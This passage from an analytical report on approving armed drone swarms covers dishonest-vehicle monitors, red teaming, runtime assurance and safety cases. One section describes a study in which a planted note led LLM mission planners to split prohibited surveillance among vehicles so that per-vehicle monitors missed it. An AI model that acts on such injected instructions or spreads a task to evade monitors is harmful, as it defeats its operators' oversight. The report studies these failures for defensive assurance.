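Francos and colleagues then added a monitor that checked whether a vehicle's position data seemed sound and whether it completed its tasks. They calibrated the position checks on more than 220,000 real observations from aerial and ground robots. These checks could expose large deviations early but became less useful when false positions were close to the true ones. The task checks took longer but kept working. Combining both left the fewest dishonest vehicles active, and in several set-ups removing dishonest vehicles made the fleet stable again.

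Trips cancelled before the monitor detected the dishonest vehicles stayed cancelled. A planner that simulated ten minutes ahead could stay unstable even after the monitor removed those vehicles, while one that simulated 20 minutes ahead recovered. Before detection, looking ahead could make matters worse, because the planner's schedule relied on future trips that the dishonest vehicles would never make. Spare capacity helped, and with 49 honest vehicles and one dishonest one, a planner looking 30 minutes ahead did better than the simpler assignment method it was built on.

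An attack swarm has much less time. The monitor judged positions over 67 minutes, while the eight-drone mission might last 20. A one-way attack drone also completes only one task, so the swarm could not learn from its record. A drone may miss its task simply because it is behind a ridge, and excluding it by mistake removes an eighth of the swarm's strength.

The experiment also left out hard cases in which dishonest vehicles create false identities, compromise the monitor, or behave well for a while to earn trust. The simulator could supply each drone's true position, but in deployment the monitor would need an independent check on it.

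The results suggest that testers should measure how long the swarm takes to exclude a compromised member and how many wrong assignments it makes in the meantime. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI-controlled robots, recommends that designers of robot teams assume by default that some members are dishonest. It also lists recovery time as a subject for further research.

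### The case that approval is impossible

A critic can use all this to argue that no amount of testing could justify approving an armed swarm:

1. An adequate approval needs evidence of how the swarm will behave in the conditions where it will be used.
2. In war, an opponent chooses those conditions.
3. Testers cannot sample an opponent's choices, because the choices follow no fixed pattern and depend on the swarm itself.
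4. The evidence for an adequate approval therefore cannot exist.

If this is right, the requirement in Directive 3000.09 to test against adaptive opponents asks for something nobody can supply.

The argument seems to rule out too much, because it would also apply to body armour. Opponents choose the ammunition, yet buyers regularly approve vests. They approve each vest only against a named threat, such as a certain bullet at a certain speed. The comparison is imperfect because an army may need new rifles to defeat a vest, but may only need to change its behaviour to defeat a swarm, which it can do quickly. Still, the comparison shows that, under the first premise, an official can limit the conditions of use instead of gathering evidence for all of them.

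An official could approve the swarm only for open ground, missions of up to 20 minutes, and radio links that never lose more than two messages in a row. The commander can largely control the terrain and mission length, but an opponent can push message loss past the limit halfway through a mission. Narrow limits therefore help most when they cover conditions the user controls. For other conditions, the swarm has to detect when it is outside the limits and do something safe (the next section covers limits the user cannot control).

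The second premise overstates what an opponent can do. An enemy can't move a ridge, and may be able to interfere with two drones but not eight. Worst-case proofs use such limits. *Robust Multi-Robot Active Target Tracking Against Sensing and Communication Attacks* (2021) proves guarantees for robots that follow moving targets while an opponent attacks a limited number of the robots. The proof covers the opponent's worst choice, so nobody has to predict which robots will be attacked.

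These guarantees can be weak. In one case in the proof, a group of robots retains at least (1 − c)³ of the best possible result, where c ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the robots' contributions overlap more. If c is 0.5, the guarantee is one eighth of the best possible result.

A bigger problem is choosing the bound. Someone has to decide that the opponent can compromise at most two drones, and a mathematical proof cannot support that decision. If all eight drones run the same software, a flaw that lets an opponent into one may let the opponent into all of them. Realistically, the opponent might then compromise either none or all eight, and a method that tolerates two would be of little use.

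### Evidence without a random sample

The third premise is correct if testers sample cases at random. But they can also search for cases where the system fails, usually with a red team, a group that tries to make the system fail as an enemy would. The Department of Defense recommends testing with simulated adversaries throughout development and using red teams once a system is in service. It acknowledges that assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats.

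When a red team finds no faults, the swarm may be robust or the team may be unimaginative. Comparing the results of two teams that work separately gives a rough estimate of how many faults they missed. If one team finds ten faults and the other finds eight, with four in common, the second team has found 40 per cent of the first team's faults. If it also found 40 per cent of all the faults there are, the total is 20. The teams have found 14 different faults, so about six remain undiscovered.

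This estimate assumes that the teams are independent and that every fault is equally easy to find. A fault that is hard for one team to find is probably hard for the other too, so the true number of faults is likely to be higher. Teams that think alike will also find the same faults and conclude too soon that few remain.

Engineers can also work backwards from the harm. In system-theoretic process analysis, they list the losses they want to avoid, then ask what would happen if each command in the system were missing, came when it shouldn't, came too early, too late or out of order, lasted too long or stopped too soon. They would therefore consider what happens if an order to reassign drone 3 arrives late, whether or not anyone thought that likely.

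The Pentagon's manual describes a team that used the method on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the required airworthiness and safety processes. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and changed the flight-test procedures in 49 places.

The best reply to the third premise is a design that behaves safely under any input. Suppose each drone carries the operator's signed target list, accepts changes only if the operator has signed them, and checks every assignment against the list before acting. Then no message from another drone, even one crafted by an opponent, can send it to a target that is not on the list. Engineers can prove this from the design of the check, without testing a sample of messages.

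Such proofs defeat the impossibility argument as stated, because they provide evidence about an opponent's choices without sampling them. But they cover only certain kinds of failure. They cannot show that the object in front of the camera is the one the operator listed, as in the example of the tractor behind the barn, so the argument's third premise still holds for the classifier.

A swarm can behave safely and still fail at its task. Under the five-second recall rule described earlier, anyone who can block the ground station's signal for more than five seconds can end the attack. An official worried mainly about unintended strikes may accept this, but a commander relying on the swarm to stop a column of tanks might press for a longer limit. That would give a drone more time to act on an order that the operator has withdrawn.

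### What opponents learn

Opponents keep learning after the software is approved. They can watch each attack and may be able to examine parts from drones that miss their targets. The Department of Defense accepts that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and recommends continuous monitoring and regular tests of fielded systems. Those tests would have to keep pace with the enemy, whose speed of learning cannot be predicted from the record before fielding.

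Designers can make it harder for an opponent to learn how the swarm behaves by making it less predictable. Suppose one allocation rule always fails in condition X, another always fails in condition Y, and the opponent can create only one of the two conditions at a time. If the swarm always uses the same rule, an opponent who works out which one can make it fail every time. Picking one of the two rules at random before each mission reduces the failure rate to half. But testers must then test both rules, and operators may be surprised when the swarm behaves differently from one mission to the next.

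Realistic tests can also reveal a swarm's weaknesses to the enemy. Anyone watching a swarm fly over an outdoor range under heavy jamming can see how it reacts, and a written record of its worst failures would be valuable to a spy. Testers can run the most sensitive trials in a simulator, which is less realistic, or classify them, which limits the number of independent reviewers. If a red team finds a weakness that engineers cannot correct before fielding, the commander needs to know about it to avoid the conditions that trigger it, but each additional unit that receives the warning gives the enemy another chance to obtain it.

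## Limits enforced while the swarm is flying

Commanders who know a swarm's weaknesses can avoid some of the conditions that trigger them, but an enemy may create others during a mission. Engineers can prepare for this with runtime assurance, which adds a small component that overrides the allocation software whenever it is about to break a limit. The allocation software can then be as complex as it needs to be, because engineers have to verify only the small component.

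American F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. His jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds before the system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The system only had to calculate whether the standard recovery would still clear the ground, regardless of why the jet was diving.

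### The Simplex architecture, step by step

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers safely on critical systems. In a drone it could work like this:

1. The complex planner, here the allocation software, proposes a command, such as sending drone 3 to target B.
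2. The monitor predicts where the drone would be a moment later if it obeyed.
3. The switching rule asks whether a simple fallback could still keep the drone within its limits from there. If so, the drone obeys the planner.
4. If not, the fallback takes over. It might drop the target and fly to a holding area.

The switching rule has to look ahead because a drone can be within its limits but already unable to stay within them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can't brake in time. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the states from which the fallback can always succeed, and the monitor switches at the edge of that region.

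Suppose a fixed-wing drone flies at 150 kilometres an hour straight towards the edge of an approved area measuring four kilometres by four. Banking at 45 degrees, it needs about 180 metres to turn parallel to the edge. If the monitor and controls take 1.5 seconds to react, it travels about 60 metres before the turn begins, so the monitor has to switch 240 metres before the edge. A cruder rule that kept drones 240 metres from every edge, whatever their direction, would stop them using 23 per cent of the area.

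The drone starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it within its limits. The monitor accepts only commands that lead to another such state, and when it rejects a command, the fallback takes over. The drone therefore always stays within its limits. This proof does not depend on how the planner works, so engineers can change the planner without repeating it.

The fallback doesn't always need to be proved safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The vehicle accepts a new fallback plan only if it passes the check, and otherwise keeps the last plan that passed.

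Designers also have to decide when the planner gets control back. If this happens too soon, the planner may steer the drone back to the limit. A drone that kept switching would repeatedly give up and reclaim its target, and the others would have to reallocate each time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) returns control only when the fallback would not be needed again for several time steps, even in the worst case.

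### Which limits one drone can check

Hobbs and colleagues describe a design with monitors at several levels, from the aircraft's stability up to the safety of its task allocations. For the eight-drone mission, the top level might enforce these limits:

| Limit | What the check needs | Can one drone check it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the approved area | Its own position and speed, and a stored boundary | Yes |
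| Attack only within 20 minutes of the order | A clock and the time of the order | Yes |
| Attack only targets on the operator's list | The operator's signed list | Yes |
| Abort after five seconds without contact with the operator | The time of the last signal | Yes |
| Send no more than two drones to a target | The other drones' assignments | No |
| Keep three drones in reserve | The other drones' assignments | No |

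A drone has to keep checking the first four limits throughout its attack, because a listed tank can drive out of the area after the drone has accepted it as a target. Eventually the drone is too close to abort. A diving drone that needs 240 metres to turn away covers that distance in just under six seconds, so a recall received during those seconds comes too late. The official should know how long this period is.

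The last two limits concern the whole swarm. If reports from drones 1 and 2 go missing, drone 3 can't tell that it is the third drone heading for target A. The distributed Simplex design faces a similar problem with collisions, because two vehicles can't satisfy a limit on their combined motion without first reaching an agreement. The design therefore assigns half of the limit to each vehicle. If both vehicles keep to their halves, they satisfy the whole limit, but the split forbids some safe combinations, such as one vehicle braking hard while the other barely slows down.

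The limit on drones per target could also be divided among the drones before take-off. The operator could issue two permits for each tank, each to a specific drone, and no drone could attack a tank without a permit for it. The limit would then hold even if every radio failed. But if both drones with permits for a tank crashed, none of the other six could attack it, and reassigning targets after losses is a main reason for using a swarm.

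Drones could be allowed to pass permits to each other. If a drone always deletes its permit before sending it to one named recipient, a lost message wastes the permit but never duplicates it. However, a drone that has been shot down cannot pass on its permit.

### Collision checks on eight real drones

In their 140 outdoor flights, Phillips and colleagues tested a limit that the drones enforced together. Every half second, each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for errors in its satellite navigation. It broadcast the box and compared it with those it received from other drones. If its box overlapped another, the drone braked and hovered until the ground station gave the all-clear.

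The whole check took about 500 to 520 milliseconds, of which broadcasting took 300 to 500. Each drone had only five milliseconds to calculate its box. Less computing time makes the boxes larger, which can cause false alarms, but this is a sensible way to fail because it makes the drones more cautious. In one comparison, two drones' boxes overlapped after one millisecond of calculation but not after 50.

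The processors could in theory have handled 3,968 drones, but the radios would have been overloaded long before that. In the second phase of flights, broadcasts took up to 2.8 seconds.

To provoke collisions, the researchers interrupted a tracking mission and ordered all the drones to the same point at the same altitude, as faulty swarm software might. The drones detected every attempt, with an average warning of 3.2 seconds. With that much warning, two drones flying head-on, each at the top speed of 10 metres a second, would be 64 metres apart. But the average doesn't show how short the shortest warning was.

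A more basic weakness is that a missing message triggers no reaction. A drone that receives no boxes carries on as if nobody were near. Phillips and colleagues therefore calculated how often drones must send their boxes for five messages to fit into the available time. If each message takes d seconds to arrive, 4 − d seconds of warning remain. Five messages span four intervals, so the interval can be at most:

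(4 − d) / 4 seconds

The published formula adds the delay instead of subtracting it, apparently by mistake, and so would allow less frequent messages on a slower network. With a typical delay of half a second, the correct maximum interval between messages is 0.875 seconds, so the half-second interval used in the tests was short enough. But if every message took 2.8 seconds to arrive, only three would fit in the time available. At the measured loss rate, and if losses were independent, the chance of receiving at least one would fall from 99 to 94 per cent.

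### A monitor that can answer "unknown"

Missing messages are just as serious for limits on the swarm's assignments. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of an unarmed reconnaissance swarm of three drones and a ground vehicle. The swarm's orders prohibited compiling a complete profile of a protected site without approval. An opponent planted a note that led the language models planning the mission to divide the collection among the vehicles. Each vehicle gathered one permitted piece, so its own monitor found nothing wrong. Only a mission monitor that combined the vehicles' reports detected the violation.

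A missing report can hide a breach of a limit on the swarm's total. In one test, four vehicles each transmitted 300 bytes, below their individual limit of 500, but their combined 1,200 bytes exceeded the swarm's limit of 900. If one vehicle's report is missing, an ordinary monitor counts only 900 bytes and reports that the swarm kept to its limit.

Kekatos and colleagues designed their monitor to detect missing reports. Each report carries a number, so a lost one leaves a gap, and a clock at the base shows when a vehicle has stopped reporting. The monitor returns "violation", "no violation" or "unknown". A "violation" result holds even if reports are missing, because further reports could only add to the total. If the monitor finds no violation, it returns "no violation" when the evidence is complete and "unknown" when it is not.

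Tests covered four kinds of mission, with all messages arriving, one report lost or one vehicle jammed. The ordinary monitor gave nine false all-clears and the new one gave none. In 500 randomised missions with a lost report, the ordinary monitor missed the violation every time, while the new one again gave no false all-clears. Kekatos and colleagues caution that these results show that the design works as intended in a controlled simulation, and do not measure its accuracy in the field.

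A monitor also needs a limit on how long a vehicle may be silent. With a two-second limit, ordinary radio delays caused almost three false warnings per mission. A five-second limit reduced this to one every two missions, and a ten-second limit eliminated them. With the ten-second limit, however, the monitor took about nine seconds to detect jamming, during which a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers 375 metres.

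The method is harder to apply to target assignments, because drones give up targets as well as claim them. If the message that drone 1 has left target A is lost, the monitor may count three drones there when only two remain, and report a false "violation". It would therefore need to report "unknown" in this case too.

The swarm also has to act on the monitor's answer. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict their surroundings, says that runtime assurance needs a fallback and a condition for switching to it, as well as an alarm. If the swarm treats "unknown" as an all-clear, the monitor will be useless under jamming, but if it treats "unknown" as a violation, anyone who can block a few reports can stop the attack. A compromise would let drones finish attacks they have already begun but accept no new assignments until the evidence is complete.

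### Shared errors, wrong labels and unsafe aborts

The monitor can fail along with the planner because the two often use the same sensors. If satellite navigation is wrong by two kilometres, the planner may send a drone to the wrong field while the monitor confirms that it is inside the approved area. The fallback may then send it to the wrong holding area. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, warns that one sensing failure can undermine both the permission to act and the fallback. Identical drones can also fail together if their shared software has a fault. *GURU* (2026) describes such faults as the main concern about common-cause failure in digital controls for nuclear plants.

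Engineers can give the monitor different sensors or algorithms from the system it checks, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) says reduces shared failures. For example, the monitor could estimate the drone's position from its speed, heading and flight time, and block attacks if the estimate disagreed with satellite navigation. This check is limited by the accuracy of the monitor's estimate. If the estimate drifts by one metre a second, it will be 1.2 kilometres out after 20 minutes, and the monitor could not reliably detect satellite navigation errors smaller than that.

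The monitor can also crash along with the planner. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and fallback run in every control cycle, which an operating-system fault can prevent. *S3A* (2012) describes moving both to a separate chip. This helps, but it adds hardware to a drone that is supposed to be cheap.

A second objection is that even a correct limit does not fix a wrong label. If the operator has approved a bus labelled as a tank, two drones can attack it without breaking any limit. The limits would at least prevent a third drone from joining the attack. A second classifier might catch some labelling mistakes, but it would also need testing and might mistake the bus for a tank too, so it would not fully answer the objection.

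The third objection is that an armed swarm may have no fallback that is always safe. A car can usually stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, but an armed drone cannot circle indefinitely. If eight drones abort, the tanks they were meant to stop may reach the commander's own troops. The drones also have to come down somewhere, still carrying their warheads.

Designers can answer part of this by defining safety narrowly, as never attacking outside the operator's order. Aborting in time then always counts as safe, and the commander plans for an aborted attack in the same way as for a miss, perhaps by keeping artillery ready. This makes the monitor's job clear, but the commander still has to deal with the danger to the troops. The official should therefore approve the fallback for a particular kind of mission, with a known place for the drones to land.

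Fallbacks can also interfere with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that might leave its permitted area because avoiding the ground takes priority. Recalling all eight drones to one holding point would repeat the command that Phillips and colleagues used to force collisions. Each drone needs its own holding point or altitude, and the engineers have to decide which limit takes priority if two conflict.

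### Approving the limits

On the test range with targets A and B, a limit of two drones per target prevents the planner from sending all three drones to the same target, but leaves it free to choose either the best division or the next best. The limit also allows the swarm to attack nothing, which leaves all 16 points of value surviving.

On this basis, an official can approve the claim that no drone will begin an attack outside the area, after the deadline, or when its assigned target is not on the operator's list. The approval should state the largest position error it allows for and the last moment at which a drone can abort. Enforcing the limit of two drones per target requires either permits or reliable messages. These limits do not justify approving the choices the planner makes within them, and Hobbs and colleagues stress that some confidence in the planner is still needed even with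 runtime assurance.

The official also needs to know how often the monitor intervenes. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) records how often simulated cars complete their missions, how often they use their fallback, and how often the monitor wrongly rejects a command. A swarm that aborts nine attacks in ten could have a perfect safety record and still be useless. Its users might also switch the monitor off. During the F-16 work, one pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots do so.

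## Assurance cases: from evidence to a decision

An official deciding whether to approve the eight-drone swarm might have a proof about its auction, records of 299 clean flights, a red team's findings and test results for the monitor. All of these can be correct while the swarm is unfit for use. For example, the proof assumes a limit on lost messages, which might hold on the flat test range but not in the hills where the unit is about to fight. Someone who reads each document separately could easily miss the problem.

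An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. Most deal with safety and are called safety cases. Hawkins (2025) recounts in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that they developed in response to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The Department of Defense recommends assurance cases for autonomous systems and treats a formal proof as one piece of evidence within a larger case. It also warns that assurance cases take a lot of time and that it can be hard to judge how much confidence a finished case deserves.

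### The parts of a case

A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "the swarm reassigns a lost drone's target within five seconds". Subclaims are smaller statements that together support the claim, for example that the other drones notice the loss within three seconds and agree on a replacement within two more. Evidence is a record of what people have observed, tested or proved, such as the timings of 30 handovers. An assumption is something the argument relies on without showing it, for example that the drones' clocks agree.

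A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of a handover that took eight seconds. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence does not support the claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, the engineers may have timed all 30 handovers with the drones on a bench.

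Bloomfield and Rushby also want the subclaims to guarantee the claim, not just make it likely. The subclaims in the handover example do not quite guarantee it, because the replacement might crash before the five seconds are up. The engineers would have to add that no second drone fails during a handover. Once this is written down, a reviewer can ask what happens if an enemy shoots down two drones at once.

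### AERoS, a process for swarms

The cloakroom requirements quoted earlier come from AERoS, a process that Abeywickrama and colleagues developed for assuring the emergent behaviour of robot swarms. They adapted it from guidance for machine learning, treating emergence, instead of learning, as the main source of complexity. It has six stages, and engineers can return to an earlier one when they find a problem. The last column of the table lists what an armed swarm would probably also need.

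| Stage | What it produces | Additions for an armed swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements for the whole swarm, based on its hazards, surroundings and intended behaviour | The operator's role, the approved envelope and the enemy |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits for normal operation, for faults and for the worst case | Limits on wrong, duplicated and outdated assignments |
| 3. Data | Requirements for test data, test environments, measures of success and a log of assumptions | Recordings of vehicles that hide, burn or pass close to civilians, and of decoys |
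| 4. Behaviour | An algorithm, the reasons for its design and the developers' own test results | The source of every target value and hit probability |
| 5. Verification | A log of results for each requirement | Red-team results and searches for the worst case |
| 6. Deployment | A log of expected differences between testing and real use, and tests of the complete system | Evidence that drones carrying warheads can abort safely |

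The approved envelope is the set of conditions, such as place, time, target types and swarm size, under which an approval holds. At each of the six stages, the engineers also fill in a template argument that connects that stage's results to a safety claim. The completed arguments make up the safety case.

Abeywickrama and colleagues tried the process on a swarm that would fetch and store coats at events with 50 to 10,000 visitors. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the researchers checked all but one of them in a simulation of their laboratory. The laboratory measures four metres by four, which is a very small space for learning about a crowd of thousands. The unchecked requirement was that visitors carry devices that send their locations to the robots. An attack swarm could not rely on anything similar, because neither enemy soldiers nor civilians will broadcast their positions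 to it.

Some of the requirements are also harder to check than they look. One allows less than one high-speed collision a day, and another allows that rate to rise by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the swarm loses all communication. If the swarm normally had one collision a day, testers would need to record more than ten million days of operation with the fault, and as many without it, to detect such a small increase reliably. A requirement for an attack swarm should therefore come with an estimate of the testing needed to check it.

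The paper does not take the cloakroom example through all six stages, and it covers safety but not ethics or regulation. It also does not cover robots that learn individually. For those, Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest adding the original machine-learning guidance. A swarm with the "in-field learning" the Pentagon wants would need that guidance too.

### One claim, built and attacked

Suppose the developers of the eight-drone swarm claim that "within the approved envelope, no drone is assigned to an object outside the operator's list." The envelope they request covers missions of up to 20 minutes over open ground. They support the claim with three subclaims, whose details are invented for this example. A sensor track is the software's running record of where one object is.

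| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A. The allocation code assigns drones only to entries on the list | A mathematical proof | The drones run the code that the engineers proved |
| B. Each entry's sensor track stays on the vehicle the operator marked | 299 flights in which no track moved to another vehicle | Real missions will resemble the flights |
| C. A monitor on each drone rejects any assignment that is not on the operator's signed list | A proof and bench tests of the monitor | The drone's copy of the list is current |

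If A and B are true, the claim follows. C is a backup for A, in case a memory error corrupts an assignment or somebody loads the wrong version of the code.

The claim is already too strong. By the statistics given earlier, 299 flights without a failure support only a failure rate below 1 in 100 missions, at 95 per cent confidence. The wording "no drone" therefore has to change to "in fewer than 1 mission in 100".

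**A track switches to the wrong object.** A listed tank passes close to a tractor, and the track following the tank continues on the tractor. The drone's target is still an entry on the list, as in the earlier barn example, so neither the proof nor the monitor prevents the attack. A reviewer finds from the flight records that the test vehicles never came within 50 metres of each other, which weakens the evidence for B.

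The developers run 40 new trials in which vehicles pass close together, and the track jumps to the wrong vehicle in six of them. If one mission in five includes such a pass, about 3 per cent of missions will have a wrong assignment, three times the limit the 299 flights seemed to support. (With only 40 trials, the chance of a jump could be anywhere from about 6 to 30 per cent.)

The developers can restrict the claim to vehicles that stay in view and at least 50 metres from any other vehicle. But a commander can't keep enemy vehicles apart, so the drones have to enforce the condition. Whenever a listed vehicle disappears from view or another comes within 50 metres of it, the software drops the target until the operator marks it again. This change to the system needs its own evidence, because a tracker that confuses two vehicles may also fail to detect that they are close together.

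**The list is out of date.** The operator realises that the fourth vehicle is an ambulance and deletes it from the list, but drone 3 does not receive the new list. The proof and the monitor both use the drone's onboard copy, which still includes the ambulance.

The five-second recall rule described earlier can fix this if each signal from the ground station also carries the number of the current list. A drone then drops its target if the signals stop or if that number is newer than its own list's. Under the same assumptions as before, a deleted target stays assigned for at most five seconds. A diving drone cannot turn away in roughly its last six seconds, so the operator has to delete the ambulance about 11 seconds before impact to be sure of saving it.

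The claim that remains is longer and weaker:

> This claim covers missions of up to 20 minutes over open ground, while each listed vehicle stays in view and at least 50 metres from any other. Fewer than 1 in 100 of these missions will have a drone assigned to an object that was not on the operator's list at any time in the previous five seconds. Assignments do not count if the drone is already too close to abort.

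As with the bus labelled as a tank, it does not show that the list is right, so a drone could hit an ambulance that the operator never noticed.

Hawkins lists five ways to answer a challenge: rebut it, change the system or the argument, add evidence that a doubtful item is reliable, require something of the users, or monitor for the problem in service. The developers have changed both the system and the argument. To address the unnoticed ambulance, they might require operators to look at every target again before the drones attack, and use training records and exercises to show that operators do so.

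### When evidence shares assumptions

Three kinds of evidence supported the original claim, but neither the proof nor the monitor helped against either defeater because both relied on the same track labels and the same copy of the list.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest judging evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. They describe a measure that compares the chance of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true with the chance of seeing it if c is false:

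(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

A result near 1 means the evidence is strong, and 0 means it is worthless. If the tracker never confuses vehicles, 299 clean flights are certain. If it confuses them at random in 1 mission out of 100, the chance of 299 clean flights is 5 per cent, and the measure is 0.90. But if it confuses vehicles only when they pass close together, 299 flights in which no vehicles do so are also certain to be clean, and the measure is 0. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend putting numbers on such judgements and think "low", "medium" and "high" are often enough. The calculation still shows why a reviewer should ask which alternative the evidence counts against.

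An assumption shared by all the tests also limits what further tests can add. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true before testing, and a test always succeeds if the claim is true and succeeds one time in ten if it is false. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case every test succeeds whether or not the claim is true.

| Successful tests | Chance that the claim is true, independent tests | Chance that the claim is true, shared assumption |
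|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 84% |
| 2 | 99% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 90.9% |

After the second test, further tests of the same kind add almost nothing. Checking the assumption is worth much more. If the developers reduced the chance that it is wrong from 10 to 1 per cent, the upper limit would rise from 90.9 to 99 per cent.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from small drones that have to detect and avoid other aircraft. The argument relied on the assumption that combining radar, cameras and broadcast position signals made detection more reliable. But when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors, and the drone was late to take evasive action in two of eight test flights. The main remedy was to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This was not possible on every aircraft,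 and it would presumably do nothing about radar clutter, another cause of the problem.

### Cases written to persuade

Developers usually write an assurance case to get approval, and they start from the conclusion they hope to reach. Critics object that this encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

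The accident critics cite most often is the loss of a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan in September 2006. Leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, looked back on it in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The Ministry of Defence had paid the aircraft's original manufacturers several hundred thousand pounds for a safety case. In his inquiry report, Haddon-Cave called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The safety case left 40 per cent of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, and few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew it existed.

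The accident is strong evidence that a bad safety case can do harm, because officials believed they had dealt with risks that remained. It is weaker evidence against safety cases in general, since Haddon-Cave concluded that a carefully prepared one would have prevented the loss, and he still calls them invaluable.

Broader evidence on safety cases is scarce. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argued that some industries that had adopted them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson disputes this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. A difference between industries would not show whether safety cases work, since drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules. According to *Ethical Assurance* (2021), nobody has conclusive evidence that safety cases make systems safer, partly because statistically meaningful data are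 hard to obtain. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that the worry about confirmation bias is credible, but point out that one could question the value of any safety activity in the same way.

An official can't wait for that research, but can make a one-sided case harder to write. Independent review can help if the reviewers examine the substance, but Haddon-Cave found that auditors tended to check whether people had followed the process. In the tracking example, such an auditor would confirm that the developers had flown 299 missions and filed the results. Only a reviewer with access to the raw flight records would discover how far apart the vehicles had been. Haddon-Cave also wanted the armed forces to write the cases themselves, with a major role for front-line crews. For a swarm, this would bring in people who know how the vehicles move in practice, but a service in a hurry to field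 the swarm would also have a reason to write a one-sided case.

His inquiry also recommended the name "risk cases", as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, but not that one, according to UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator created after the inquiry.

Reviewers who arrive at the end may find faults that have become too expensive to correct. Hawkins therefore wants developers to challenge each level of the argument as they build it. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and propose a countercase, a full argument for the opposite conclusion. For the swarm, a second team would have to argue that a drone will be assigned to an unlisted object within the approved envelope. That team would have a strong reason to run tests in which two vehicles drive past each other.

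The official also needs a record of the doubts, including those the developers dismissed. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater, recording which claim it affects, who found it and how, what the developers did about it, and what risk remains. Hawkins also advises keeping the history of resolved challenges, but outside the main diagram so that readers can still follow the argument.

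Counting doubts can mislead. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that reports confidence as the number of resolved defeaters out of the total. A developer who had resolved neither of the two defeaters in the example would score 0 out of 2. The same developer could add 18 trivial defeaters, resolve them all, and score 18 out of 20 without making the swarm any safer. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking" and admit that their cards cannot prevent it.

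### Approve, narrow or refuse

A completed case gives the official three choices. Suppose the official will accept a wrong assignment in at most 1 mission out of 100.

**Approval** means that the evidence supports the claim throughout the envelope the developers asked for, and that the official knowingly accepts the remaining doubts. In the example, this would require trials in which vehicles pass close together as often as in real missions and wrong assignments stay below the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby allow some doubts to remain, provided that people have looked for doubts thoroughly, made a deliberate decision about each one they found, and left none that would credibly change the conclusion.

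If the evidence supports the claim in only some of the requested conditions, the official could approve the swarm for those conditions alone. Haddon-Cave notes that the armed forces normally release systems with limitations. For example, the official could approve the swarm for open ground and well-separated vehicles, once tests had shown that the drones reliably drop a target when another vehicle comes too close.

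The swarm must also remain useful within the narrower envelope. If most columns bunch up at bridges and junctions, the drones will keep abandoning their targets there, and the commander may need another weapon. Developers can later present new evidence to request a wider envelope, much as in the junior-doctor approach of Porter and colleagues.

A promise to finish the tests after fielding does not narrow the envelope. If the official approves the swarm for all terrain on condition that the developers study close passes within six months, units can meanwhile use it where vehicles pass close together.

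**Refusal** is the right decision when the evidence does not support the claim under any set of conditions that would be both useful and enforceable, for example if the drones often failed to notice another vehicle within 50 metres. The developers' failure to make their case is enough reason to refuse, even without proof that the swarm is dangerous. A useful refusal identifies the deciding defeater and the evidence that would answer it, so that the developers can, in this example, correct the tracker instead of rewriting the argument.

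## Approving software that keeps changing

If the developers correct the tracker, the swarm they resubmit for approval will differ from the one that flew the 299 missions. Somebody has to decide how much of the evidence from those missions still applies, and do so again after every later update.

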